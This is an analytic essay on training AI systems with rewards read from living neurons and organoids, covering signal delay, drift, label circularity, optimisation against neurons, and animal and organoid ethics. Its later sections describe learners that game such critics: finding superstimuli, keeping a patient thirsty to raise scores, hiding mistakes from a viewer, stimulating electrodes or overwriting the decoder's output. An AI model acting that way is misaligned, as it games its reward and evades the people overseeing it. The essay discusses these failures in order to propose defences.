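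The actor in the experiment was less extreme but had the same weakness. It used only the latest trial for each update, and its learning rule made larger changes after bad marks than after good ones. Once it had learned the task, correct good marks hardly changed it, but a single false bad mark could undo what it had learned.

An actor that averages its critic's marks can do better than the critic. If each mark is independently right 72% of the time, an actor that follows the majority of the last 11 chooses correctly 94% of the time. The actor in the rat experiment also did better than its critic, probably because each trial had several steps, so one wrong mark did not decide the outcome. But averaging works only if each mark is matched to the right action and means the same thing from one day to the next.

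### Marks that arrive late

An fNIRS reading lags behind the event by five to seven seconds. In that time, a robot that moves twice a second makes 10 to 14 more moves, so software that credits each reading to the current move rewards the wrong one.

Delay can make even a perfect critic misleading. Suppose a robot alternates between careful and careless movement every six seconds, and the critic's reaction lags by six seconds. Each careful stretch then receives the reaction to the careless stretch before it, and vice versa, so J is −1.

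Shifting the readings back by six seconds fixes this example, but only if the lag is constant. If it varies between five and seven seconds, a reading could belong to any of about five moves. The learner can divide the credit among them, and over many episodes the credit given to moves that were nearby by chance averages out. This takes more tries than a constant lag would, and it doesn't work for moves that always occur together. If the robot always lowers its arm just before it opens its gripper, the readings can't show which of the two upset the person.

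The delay in blood flow did limited damage in the Tufts experiments. Santaniello and colleagues labelled each window of the recording by what the program was doing at the end of it. If the program began to fail at second 20, they labelled the window from second 14 to second 20 "bad", although the blood flow in it reflected events between about second 8 and second 14. Later windows had the right label because the program kept failing until the end of the episode. The delay could cause more labelling errors with a robot that is still learning, because it can make a good move and a bad one within the same second.

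The group's 2026 study of robot training used four-second windows, which are shorter than the lag. Santaniello and colleagues say this avoids the problem of assigning credit, and they leave correcting for the delay to future work. A window that opens when the robot acts would close before most of the response arrives.

The robot could also wait seven seconds after every move, but this limits it to about 500 moves an hour. Trying each of the two actions in the earlier example 4,100 times would take 16 hours, with someone watching throughout.

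EEG avoids most of the measurement delay, but it cannot make people notice mistakes sooner. If a robot cracks a cup and the owner notices the next morning, her brain responds when the robot may be sweeping the floor. The learning system must then work out which of the previous day's movements caused the crack.

### What drifts, and how fast

Engineers call a signal *non-stationary* if its relation to what it measures changes over time. Signals from living tissue change for several reasons.

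**Electrodes move and fail.** Pohlmeyer and colleagues explain that small movements between the brain and an electrode make neurons appear in or vanish from a recording, tissue grows around the electrodes, and the electrode material degrades. They give no rates for these processes, but one of their marmosets lost half of its recorded signals when a connector broke between days 9 and 16 of a test. Most laboratories at the time avoided the problem by recalibrating their decoders at least once a day.

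**Neurons change what they respond to.** Some of this change is ordinary learning. In the juice example, the prediction error at delivery halves on every trial, so a decoder fitted on the first few trials would soon assign little value to a full drop of juice. Neurons can also change their responses while the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call *representational drift* and usually study over days or weeks. None of the experiments with biological critics measured how quickly drift affects a value signal.

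**Familiar goals produce a weaker response.** Mahmoudi and Sanchez cite evidence that the nucleus accumbens becomes habituated to particular goals, although they did not measure how fast. In their simulations, they stopped the actor from learning once it had mastered a task, partly for this reason. Habituation is more harmful with the critic they used for the real rat, which had to output either +1 or −1. As the neural response fades, that critic's output becomes random but stays at full strength, whereas a critic whose output shrank with the response would only slow the learning.

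The two marmosets usually lost interest after 30 to 50 trials, when they had eaten enough treats, and began to fidget or fell asleep. If a learner tries one action in the first 20 trials and another in the next 20, the second will look worse because the animal is less hungry. The experimenter can avoid this by alternating the actions, but cannot make the animal stay hungry for longer. At 50 trials a day, the 8,200 tries in the earlier example would take more than five months, and the electrodes and neurons would change in that time.

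**Cultures are fragile and keep developing.** Organoids can survive for more than a year, but the ones that balanced a pole changed from hour to hour. DishBrain's cultures tolerated only about 90 minutes of testing at a time. No one has used a culture as a critic, but if someone did, a decoder fitted to it might need refitting within hours.

### If the critic drifts instead of the actor

The marmoset experiment is the best evidence that a reinforcement learner can cope with changing neural inputs. After the tenth trial, Pohlmeyer and colleagues removed a random half of the motor cortex signals that controlled the robot arm, and the system regained good control within five trials. It also recovered within five trials when they added signals they had previously hidden. In simulations, a fixed decoder's performance fell almost to chance after it lost half of its inputs and did not recover.

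The system also worked for up to 17 days without starting over, and the broken connector reduced its performance by only about four percentage points. It learned quickly partly because the software stored every trial of the session and, after each new movement, trained on all of them ten times.

All of this depended on a computed critic that was always right. When the researchers made the critic less accurate, control got worse, and they concluded that it may be better to update the system only when confidence in the feedback is high.

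If the feedback comes from the nucleus accumbens and the critic's electrodes fail, the actor may receive a run of negative feedback after ten good trials, even though its movements are as good as before. The feedback would look the same if the actor's inputs had changed and its movements were now wrong. In the marmoset experiment, the actor's inputs were always the cause, so it was right to adapt quickly. If the critic is the cause, an actor that can relearn a task in five trials may unlearn it just as fast.

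When an electrode loses neurons, the decoder's accuracy usually falls towards chance, but picking up different neurons in their place can do more damage. If the electrode loses an accumbens unit that fires more near the target and picks up a neighbour that fires less there, the decoder may classify progress towards the target as movement away from it. Enough such changes would push J below zero.

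The learner's measured reward would not reveal the problem. If a critic has drifted until it accepts 40% of successes and 60% of failures, a machine that succeeds on 90% of its tries gets a good mark on 42% of them, while a machine that succeeds on 10% gets a good mark on 58%. Measured reward therefore rises as the learner gets worse, and an engineer who watched only that number would think training was going well. In Rad and colleagues' theory, error rates can change during training, and the current value of J sets the direction of learning. If the critic failed slowly, the machine would improve until J reached zero and then begin to lose what it had learned.

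### What it takes to correct a drifting critic

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the decoder by presenting the tissue with events whose quality is already known and checking the decoder's marks against them. The machine learns nothing new during these trials. To measure a recognition rate near 72% to within five percentage points (two standard errors), an experimenter needs about 320 known successes, and about as many known failures to measure how often the decoder mistakes a failure for a success. At 50 trials a day, this takes about 13 days. A margin of ten points would reduce it to just over three days.

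The known events must also resemble the unknown ones. Calibrating with dropped cups does not show how often the critic misses a cracked cup, and this difference caused the error in the cup example. The experimenter therefore needs reliable labels for every kind of action the machine might take, and those labels would be close to the complete reward function the living critic was supposed to replace.

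Some methods recalibrate without labels by adjusting the decoder so that today's readings have the same overall pattern as yesterday's. This works if the mix of events has stayed the same, but training a robot is supposed to change that mix. Suppose an engineer resets the decoder every morning so that half of its marks are good and half bad. Once the robot succeeds 90% of the time, at least 40% of the decoder's marks must wrongly rate a success as bad, and that minimum rises as the robot improves further.

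Pooling signals from several people reduces random mistakes. If 11 people watch the same robot and each decoder is independently right 72% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time, just as with 11 marks from one critic. But people who watch the same event will often miss the same things, and a majority vote won't correct those mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used together as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. No one knows how many independent votes a group of human brains would be worth.

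The Tufts group pooled data differently, training one decoder on recordings from many people. This gives the decoder more examples, but a new person still has to supply labelled data. The method also requires a label to mean the same thing for everyone. If half the volunteers like a fast robot and the rest find it alarming, a single label for "good" is wrong for half of them.

These remedies all treat a change in the signal as a fault. This is reasonable for a movement decoder, because the person still wants the cursor to go left even if her neurons now encode that differently. But a value signal may also change because her preferences have changed. A woman who liked having a robot tidy her desk in March may be tired of it by May. If an engineer sees the signal drop and recalibrates the decoder with the labels from March, he will train it to output approval she no longer feels. Someone has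 to ask her whether she still likes it, because the drop could come from either the electrode or a change in her opinion.

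## Knowing what the tissue is judging, and optimising against it

Anyone who trains a decoder has to decide which events count as good before they can interpret the recordings. In most experiments so far, the designers decided this themselves, using a known target or the choices of a near-optimal program. They would learn nothing new from a decoder that reproduced such labels perfectly.

### Labels that go in a circle

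Suppose a volunteer watches 100 simulated landings, and the designer labels a landing "bad" if the spacecraft tilts. The volunteer cares more about hard landings than crooked ones, but she agrees with 90 of the labels. One decoder reads her opinion perfectly, while another detects only whether she has noticed a tilt. The opinion decoder matches 90% of the designer's labels and the tilt detector matches 100%, so the designer keeps the tilt detector.

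A decoder can in principle be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. If the labels match her opinion nine times in ten, training may still pick out the brain activity that goes with her approval. The decoder's output would then match her opinion on the ten landings where the labels don't. But the designer would count these as ten errors, because they contradict the labels, and could not distinguish them from noise.

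Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study and recommend labels that capture the user's preference more directly. The problem affected even the task in which participants steered the robot themselves. If a participant took a detour on purpose, the labels still compared her move with what the near-optimal program would have done.

The labels could instead come from the volunteer, who could rate each landing, choose between pairs of recordings, or give up some of her payment to decide which program flies next. A decoder trained on her answers would at least be based on her own judgements. But her answers are stated preferences and choices, which brain signals were supposed to improve on. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, reject asking people directly about their preferences because psychologists have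 found self-report to be a poor measure of them. If they are right, a decoder fitted to self-report will reproduce its faults. A reasonable compromise is to collect slow, careful judgements on a few hundred events and use the decoder for the thousands that nobody has time to judge this way.

The designer also needs to test the decoder on cases where designer and volunteer disagree. Suppose that on its shortest path, a robot arm would carry a full cup of coffee over the volunteer's laptop. The near-optimal program takes that path, so its labels mark any detour as bad, while the volunteer is relieved to see one. If the decoder rates the detour as good, it has picked up something that was not in the designer's labels. But it may only be detecting that she is more alert when coffee passes over her laptop, so the test also needs startling events that she approves of, such as the arm catching a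 falling cup. The sugar-water test suggested earlier for the rat works the same way.

Santaniello and colleagues point out that feedback through speech or movement can exclude people with motor or speech impairments. These people might be among those who benefit most from a decoder, but those who can't speak or press a button can supply few independent labels of their own. Their decoders would have to rely on a designer's labels or on other people's recordings, and the Tufts decoders did no better than chance on a new person.

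### What activity in a region can show

*Reverse inference* means reasoning from activity in a brain region to the mental state behind it. It is unreliable because most regions are active in many mental states. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack drew attention to the problem in 2006 with a calculation about Broca's area, a region long associated with language. If a task has a 50% chance of involving language, activity in Broca's area raises that chance to only about 69%.

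The answer also depends on how common each state is. Suppose a region becomes active in 80% of the events a person likes and 40% of the events she dislikes. If she likes half of what a robot does, the probability that she liked an event that activated the region is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. If the robot is early in training and she likes only a tenth of what it does, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or 18%, so the same activity usually accompanies something she dislikes.

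A decoder that uses a pattern across many regions can do better than this, and its designer can measure how much better. But the decoder learns to separate only the states in its training data. If every pleasant event in that data was also surprising, the decoder may have learned to detect surprise.

Recording from single neurons does not remove the problem. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, explain that one neuron in the visual cortex may respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They think such neurons detect small features that recur in unrelated scenes and that people have trouble picking out in a whole picture. If so, people could not reliably report what their own neurons respond to.

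### Beliefs and values

Inferring values from behaviour has a similar problem. Suppose two unmarked jars stand by a kettle, one with sugar and one with salt, and a woman puts a spoonful from the left jar in her coffee. Let p be how likely she thinks it is that the left jar holds the sugar. For her, the expected value of the left jar minus that of the right jar is:

(2p − 1) × (R(sugar) − R(salt))

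R is the reward she gets from each taste. She takes the left jar if the product is positive. This happens if she thinks the sugar is on the left and prefers sugar, but also if she thinks the sugar is on the right and prefers salt. Watching her choose the left jar a hundred times does not tell us which is true if her beliefs stay the same.

Sennesh and Ramstead conclude that nobody can work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour without separately knowing how it forms beliefs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same problem arises with planning ability, because a person who plans perfectly for one set of rewards acts exactly like a person who plans as badly as possible for the opposite set. In daily life, people infer what others want by making assumptions, such as that someone reaching for a jar in their own kitchen usually knows what is in it.

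Neural data reduce the ambiguity. If the woman tastes the coffee and her brain responds as it does to other foods she dislikes, she probably wanted sugar and picked the wrong jar. Her face would probably show this too. But a recording adds new ambiguities. A prediction error of 0.2 at the end of an episode could mean that she received a reward of 1 and expected 0.8, or that she received 0.5 and expected 0.3. Her expectation is a belief, so the signal depends on both belief and value, much as her choice did. Signals from the body have the same problem. Sennesh and Ramstead give the example of a raised heart rate, which a person may experience as attraction or as the effect of exercise, depending on what she believes.

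They propose that an AI should model how people's emotional states form, including the bodily conditions behind them, and they think this might supply the missing assumptions. They start with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that moves towards some things and away from others. The worm can link cues that occur together but not cues separated in time, so its movements depend on what it senses now rather than on predictions.

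Even a perfect recording from this worm would leave something out. Its sensory neurons respond to relative changes:

signal ≈ rate of change of log(concentration)

The total signal is the same when the concentration of an attractive chemical doubles from 1 to 2 as when it doubles from 10 to 20. An observer could therefore work out where the chemical is most concentrated but not how much of it there is. The worm's internal state also changes how much weight each chemical carries. Mice and people do learn predictions over time, so anyone who studies them has to account for their beliefs as well.

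### Inspecting the critic

Artificial reward models can also learn the wrong thing from their labels, but an engineer who suspects this has more ways to investigate than she would with living tissue. She can make a thousand copies of the model, rerun an input and get the same score, change one internal number and see what happens, or test millions of inputs overnight. She may still not understand the model, because large networks are hard to interpret even when every number is visible.

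Living tissue allows much less testing than artificial networks do. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) compared artificial visual units' responses to more than 1.4 million images, but screened a live monkey neuron with only 2,550 natural images. Each image took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, including the pause after it, so showing 1.4 million once would take about four days without a break. The monkeys worked for one to three hours at a time. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) evaluated the group's image-search method on artificial units because testing it as thoroughly on living neurons would have been prohibitive.

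Replaying an input is also unreliable. During one experiment by Ponce and colleagues, a neuron's response to unchanged reference pictures declined, presumably because the cell had adapted to them. Experimenters can edit the tissue by silencing chosen groups of cells, but this is much coarser than changing one number in a file.

A software copy fitted to recordings of the tissue would restore these options. Mineault and colleagues call such copies of sensory systems "digital twins". But a copy is least reliable on unusual inputs. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes a model of monkey visual neurons that predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy, but only about 54% on synthetic images designed to make the neurons fire as much as possible. Training a learner to raise its score will push it towards this kind of input.

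### Searching for what makes a neuron fire

These image searches are the most direct evidence of what happens when an algorithm optimises against living neurons. Ponce and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, in six monkeys. A generator network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. The search started with 40 grey textures. The software counted the neuron's spikes shortly after each picture appeared, and had no other information about the neuron. It then kept the ten best lists and made 30 new ones by mixing and slightly altering existing lists, favouring those that had produced more spikes. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds, or about 7,500 different pictures.

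The response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, while responses to reference pictures stayed stable or fell slightly. Ponce and colleagues also compared each site's strongest response to a synthetic picture with its strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic picture was stronger in 24 of them.

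The winning pictures were usually far from natural. Among 2,550 natural images, one neuron responded best to the faces and torsos of monkeys. The search guided by that neuron produced a brown shape on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. If an engineer had used this neuron as a monkey detector and rewarded a program for each spike, the program would have learned to produce brown shapes like this one. One site, though, responded about 4% more strongly to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown than to anything the search had found.

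In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used software to search for images that would strongly activate neurons in area V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway. They fitted a model to the neurons' responses to ordinary images, adjusted the pixels of new images to maximise the model's prediction, and showed the results to the monkeys. The images drove 68% of the recorded sites beyond their highest natural response. According to MIT News, they produced about 40% more activity on average than natural images did. For most of the neurons tested, the researchers could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase in its neighbours' activity. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), images that began from different random pixels ended up looking alike, so the search was probably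 not finding them by chance.

Limiting how often a learner can consult a biological critic may not protect the critic from this method. A learner with old recordings could build its own model of the critic, search that model for high-scoring inputs, and use the live tissue only at the end. The model does not have to be very accurate, since one with 54% accuracy on synthetic images was good enough.

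These experiments used visual neurons, which do not signal whether anything is good. Reward neurons may be harder to mislead. If an odd pattern raises a rat's expectation of water and no water comes, the rat will learn to ignore the pattern. Innate reactions offer less protection because they may not fade with experience. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of the parent's head.

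Researchers have started to apply image synthesis to the amygdala, a region involved in valuation. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a search for images that maximise the predicted response of the human amygdala and its parts. The search used models, not live tissue. Nobody appears to have run a live search against dopamine neurons or the nucleus accumbens.

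### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Experiments on reward circuits themselves began in the 1950s with a much simpler way to raise a signal, electrical stimulation. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that a rat exploring an open space kept returning to the place where it had last received a brief electrical pulse through an electrode in its brain. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery. The rats would press a lever repeatedly for just a pulse to the septal area, about as readily as they worked for natural rewards, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

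Later experiments tested what the animals would do to get the stimulation. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles or crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever. *Dopamine and Beyond*, another 2022 review, reports that rats choose the stimulation over food and water.

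*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* gives evidence against the common belief that long-term stimulation ruins an animal's health. Rats that received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. The rats received the stimulation whatever they did, so the study doesn't show what a rat would give up to get it, though it is good evidence of how the current affects a rat's body.

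The lever let the rats trigger the reward signal without the things it normally follows, such as food. They worked for the signal but, given Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, may not have enjoyed it. With a biological critic, the artificial learner would look for a similar way to trigger the signal, and the tissue would receive the pulses. The learner would have no hunger or fatigue to make it stop.

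### More searching and worse results

Optimising against an artificial reward model can help at first and do harm later. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other, mostly smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose and then fell. The "python" answers in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues are a more extreme case of the same failure.

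To see why this happens, suppose a program designs greeting cards and learns from the response of a viewer's brain. Ordinary designs have a value from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and the response measures that value correctly. But one design in a thousand contains a pattern that produces a response of 14, although nobody would want the card and its value is 0. The program tries a number of random designs and keeps the one with the highest response.

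| Designs tried | Chance of finding the pattern | Average measured score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12.5 | 3.7 |

True value peaks at about 30 designs, although the critic judges 99.9% of all designs correctly. An engineer who checked the critic on 100 random cards would have a 90% chance of finding no fault. With 1,000 designs, the program usually ends up with a worthless card that has an excellent score.

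### Getting a high score without a good outcome

The greeting-card program reached its high score through an extreme stimulus. Such stimuli arrive through the person's ordinary senses, so securing the electronics does not keep them out. They could be lights, sounds, movements or phrases as well as patterns. The learner can produce them without intending harm, just as the algorithm that bred the monkey pictures was not trying to trick a neuron.

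A learner can also change the person's condition so that ordinary events score higher. Suppose a robot brings water to a patient in bed and learns from her response to each glass. If her relief grows with the square of the hours since her last drink, then over eight hours a glass every hour earns 8 × 1 = 8 points and a glass every four hours earns 2 × 16 = 32, so the robot learns to keep her thirsty. A critic that also recorded her growing discomfort could remove this incentive, but a decoder that reads only the second or so after each glass would not detect that discomfort.

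Critics based on error-related potentials, such as the one in the Bremen experiments, have the simpler weakness of counting the absence of a response as approval. A person looking out of the window produces no error-related potential when a robot drops a cup, so the robot could raise its score by boring her or by making its mistakes out of her sight. To prevent this, the software would need to check that she was watching and withhold the reward if she was not.

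The learner could also tamper with the signal. Many electrode arrays can stimulate neurons as well as record from them, so a learner that controlled the stimulation could use it to trigger its own reward, much as Olds's rats stimulated their own brains. It might not need the neurons to respond. In the DishBrain pilot studies, pulses from the software leaked into the recorded activity, so a learner rewarded for high activity could have earned its reward by sending more pulses. A program on the same computer as the decoder could overwrite the decoder's output directly.

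The simulated arms in the published experiments could not have tampered with the equipment because they had no access to it. Engineers can deny a more capable learner access by running the decoder on a separate machine and giving the learner no control over stimulation. They cannot separate the learner from the person in the same way, because she has to see its behaviour to judge it.

### Limiting the search

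The simplest defence is to search less. In the greeting-card example, stopping after 30 designs gives nearly the best result possible. But the engineer sees only the measured score, which keeps rising. To know when to stop, she has to ask people what they think of some of the cards, so she still needs a source of judgement other than the neurons.

She can also restrict what the learner can produce. Wang and Ponce tested something close to this by running two searches at once for the same neural site, one with a generator that makes abstract textures and the other with one that makes realistic pictures of objects. For one inferotemporal site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally for both, apparently because the bird's neck had a similar curved edge.

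Across the inferotemporal sites, the two generators ended up evoking similar firing rates, so restricting the search to realistic objects did not lower the score much. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, however, the texture search succeeded in all ten sessions and the object search in none. How much a restriction lowers the score therefore depends on which neurons serve as the critic. A restriction also does not ensure that the score measures what the engineer wants, since a generator limited to realistic pictures would draw birds for a neuron that responds to curves.

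### Using several critics

An engineer could record from several people and reward the learner with only the lowest of their scores. If three people's brains each overreact to one pattern in a thousand, and their errors are independent, only one pattern in a billion will fool all three. But people's mistakes overlap, as with the majority votes described earlier. Gull chicks share the same overreaction to the red rod, so taking the lowest score from ten of them would not have helped.

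Averaging is weaker than taking the lowest score, because one very strong response can make up for several weak ones. Ponce and colleagues ran searches guided by the average response of up to 32 recording sites in an array. In three monkeys, 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites fired more as the pictures evolved, so a single search could increase the firing of most neurons in a neighbourhood. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the method might also work with coarser recordings, even fMRI.

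Experiments with artificial reward models have had similar results. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that using several reward models cautiously greatly reduced over-optimisation. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake. Combining different kinds of critic, such as a brain signal, a written safety rule and a panel of raters, should work better than adding more brains, because different kinds of critic are less likely to share mistakes.

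### Using the tissue as an auditor

Developers could also use the tissue to check the learner rather than train it. They would train a robot on ordinary rewards, have people watch the finished robot, and use the viewers' brain recordings to find moments when the ordinary reward was high but the viewers reacted badly. A person would then look into each one. A false alarm would take a few minutes to investigate and would not alter the robot. The robot would also have had no chance to learn which patterns the decoder scores highly.

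This protection weakens if developers keep retraining a robot until it passes, because they are then optimising against the audit themselves. Suppose the audit misses 10% of faulty robots, and the developers build 20 faulty versions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, using new viewers for each audit, and finding out why a version failed before they build the next one.

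## The ethical cost to animals, donors and the tissue itself

Developers who use living tissue to train or audit a machine need tissue that responds to events as good or bad. A rat watching a robot arm can do this because it wants water. That desire also makes it possible to harm the rat, because it is worse off when it goes without water.

### From value to harm

The problem is easiest to see as an argument, in which "tissue" includes the animal or person it belongs to:

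1. Tissue can make value judgements of its own only if events matter to it.
2. If events matter to it, some of them are bad for it.
3. To learn how it responds to bad events, researchers have to expose it to some.
4. It is wrong to do this without a good enough reason.

If the argument is right, researchers need the strongest justification for using the tissue whose judgements are most valuable.

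The argument's weak point is the word "matter". Drought is bad for a tomato plant, but few people think a gardener who forgets to water it wrongs the plant, presumably because it feels nothing. The fourth premise seems to apply only to tissue that has experiences, while the first might hold for tissue that sorts events into good and bad without experiencing anything. Such tissue would supply a value signal without harming anyone.

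Reward signals and pleasure are separable. Berridge's rats still showed signs of liking sugar after losing nearly all the dopamine in the striatum, so dopamine neurons in a dish could perhaps signal prediction errors without feeling anything. But the experimenter would have to supply them with information about rewards, and a computer could calculate the errors from the same information. Living tissue is attractive mainly because it might react to events nobody foresaw. So far only whole animals and people do this, although nobody has shown that it requires conscious experience.

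Giving an organoid senses and needs would make it a better critic, because its judgements would mean something, but it would also make experience more likely and remove some of the reasons for thinking the organoid can't suffer. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of an Asilomar conference of scientists, ethicists and patient advocates, lists reasons why current organoids are unlikely to be conscious. Outside an animal, they have no sense organs, no means of acting on the world and no internal environment to regulate. They also lack the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals.

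Developers can also use recordings, which reduce the harm per experiment because one animal's data can serve many experiments. But they have to use live animals again to get judgements of behaviour the machine has learned since the recordings were made.

Consenting people are the best alternative. Volunteers understand what they have agreed to, can stop when they like, and suffer little more than boredom from watching a simulated spacecraft land or crash. However, people who can give informed consent can usually also say what they think of a landing, so their brain signals are only useful if they add information to those answers. The signals would add the most for people who cannot speak or press a button, but these people also find it hardest to give or withdraw consent.

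### What the work asks of an animal

Mahmoudi and Sanchez trained their rat until it reached the 80% standard on the task, then implanted a 32-electrode array in its brain. It had up to two weeks to recover before the experiment continued. Three other rats, whose recordings showed how the accumbens responds to reward, received 16 electrodes each. These rats earned 0.04 millilitres of water, about one drop, for each correct lever press. The university's animal care committee approved the procedures.

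Water works as a reward only when a rat is thirsty, so laboratories that use it usually limit what the animal drinks between sessions. Researchers also commonly kill an implanted animal at the end of a study to check where the electrodes were.

The rat's bad outcomes, a tone and no water, were mild compared with the electric shocks that some other experiments use. An experimenter can produce a negative prediction error with an even milder outcome, because the error depends on what the animal expected. A rat that expects three drops and gets one has an error of −2, even though it still received a reward.

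But a critic trained with smaller treats only learns to recognise when the rat gets less water than it expected. If a developer wants to use the rat's neurons to flag a robot's behaviour as dangerous, the decoder needs examples of the rat's response to danger, and someone has to frighten the rat to get them.

### How many animals a million labels would take

No one has trained a machine on an animal's judgements at scale, so any figure for animal use depends on assumptions. A simple estimate is:

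labels per animal = trials per day × days of good recording × share of trials left after calibration × share of implants that work

Suppose each trial gives one label and an animal does 50 trials a day, the most that the marmosets described earlier usually did before losing interest. Suppose also, as guesses, that a fifth of trials go on calibration, four in five implants work, and no label is used twice. The marmoset system ran for at most 17 days without starting over, and 100 days is an optimistic guess for how long good recording could last. On average, an animal would then supply 544 labels over 17 days (50 × 17 × 0.8 × 0.8) or 3,200 over 100 days.

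| Labels needed | Animals, if recordings last 17 days | Animals, if they last 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 | 16 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 184 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,839 | 313 |

The first row is the number of tries from the earlier comparison between success rates of 55% and 50%, with a critic as accurate as the rat's. The last is roughly the scale on which Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. (A rat could not judge a chatbot's answers, so this only gives a sense of how much feedback a large model can use.)

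The number of animals grows in proportion to the number of labels, and halving the difference between two actions quadruples both. Software can read several marks from one trial. If the marks were independent, twenty per trial would reduce 313 animals to 16, but neighbouring marks are not independent.

If half the labels have to be negative, each rat in the 100-day case goes through 2,500 trials without a reward. Laboratories in Great Britain carry out more than two million procedures on animals each year, so even the largest total in the table is small by comparison. But the justification for using rats is weak if the experimenters' equipment can already detect success without them, as with the robot arm.

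The legal protection of these animals depends on where the work takes place and who pays for it. British law requires a licence for harmful procedures on any living vertebrate. In the United States, the main federal animal welfare law excludes rats and mice bred for research. Institutions that take federal health funding must still have their animal experiments reviewed, but an AI company that pays for its own rat experiments might face no federal review requirement.

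### Can an organoid feel anything?

The neurobiologist Muotri (2023), in *Brain Model Technology and Its Implications*, says his laboratory's organoids have about 2.5 million neurons each, compared with roughly 1 million in a bee. Some researchers think bees may be sentient, but the comparison is less worrying than it first seems because neuron counts don't measure what the neurons do. A bee's neurons guide its body from flower to flower, and an organoid's neurons do nothing comparable.

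Muotri's other evidence is the electrical activity of his organoids, which begin to produce rhythms at about four months. A machine learning program found that, from 25 weeks, these rhythms changed with age much as the brain activity of premature babies does. The laboratory also found that an anaesthetic stopped the activity it was measuring. According to one theory, this would mean that organoids have the components necessary for consciousness. Many neuroscientists doubt that theory, and a drug that quiets neurons would do so whether or not the organoid felt anything. Muotri does not treat any of these results as conclusive either way.

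*Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) compares organoids with tissue that surgeons and researchers have cut from human and animal brains. Such tissue can be larger and more mature than an organoid and may have formed memories, yet people generally regard it as having no experiences or moral status. Anyone who worries about organoids but not about removed brain tissue should therefore explain why.

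Comparing organoids with surgically removed cortex reveals an inconsistency in people's attitudes, but it can't show which attitude is right, since people could be wrong about the removed tissue. The comparison also fits a simple organoid better than one built to act as a critic, which, unlike removed cortex, would be given a camera, a source of reward and months of training.

Transplanting an organoid into an animal would give it a body without anyone having to build one. In 2022, researchers put human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, where the tissue matured, connected with the host and could influence the rats' behaviour. A transplanted organoid could in principle receive information about what a machine had done and whether the rat was fed afterwards. But this brings back all the ethical problems of using a rat, and the transplant might also change what the rat can feel. Participants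 at the Asilomar Conference pointed out that animal care committees normally assume a species' capacities stay the same.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Part of the public concern comes from the claim, in the title of the 2022 DishBrain paper, that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers objected to the claim that a single layer of cortical neurons had behaved intelligently and sentiently. They thought the widespread negative reaction from scientists was legitimate.

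Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense. The free-energy principle gives precise meanings to several everyday words, such as "surprise", and they said they had meant to give "sentience" a more modest meaning in the same way. They denied overselling the work and suggested that papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

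The DishBrain paper defined sentience roughly as responsiveness to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat would arguably meet that definition. In animal welfare, sentience usually means the capacity to feel, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report of May 2026, defines it as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. A glossary would help specialists, but most people who saw the headline never read one. Balci's group had the better case on this point, whatever the intention behind the word was.

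A commentary from the Prindle Institute distinguishes self-awareness from the ability to feel pain and pleasure, and concludes that DishBrain had neither. On a view derived from Immanuel Kant, any self-aware being is an end in itself, so using one purely as a measuring instrument would be wrong even if it felt no discomfort.

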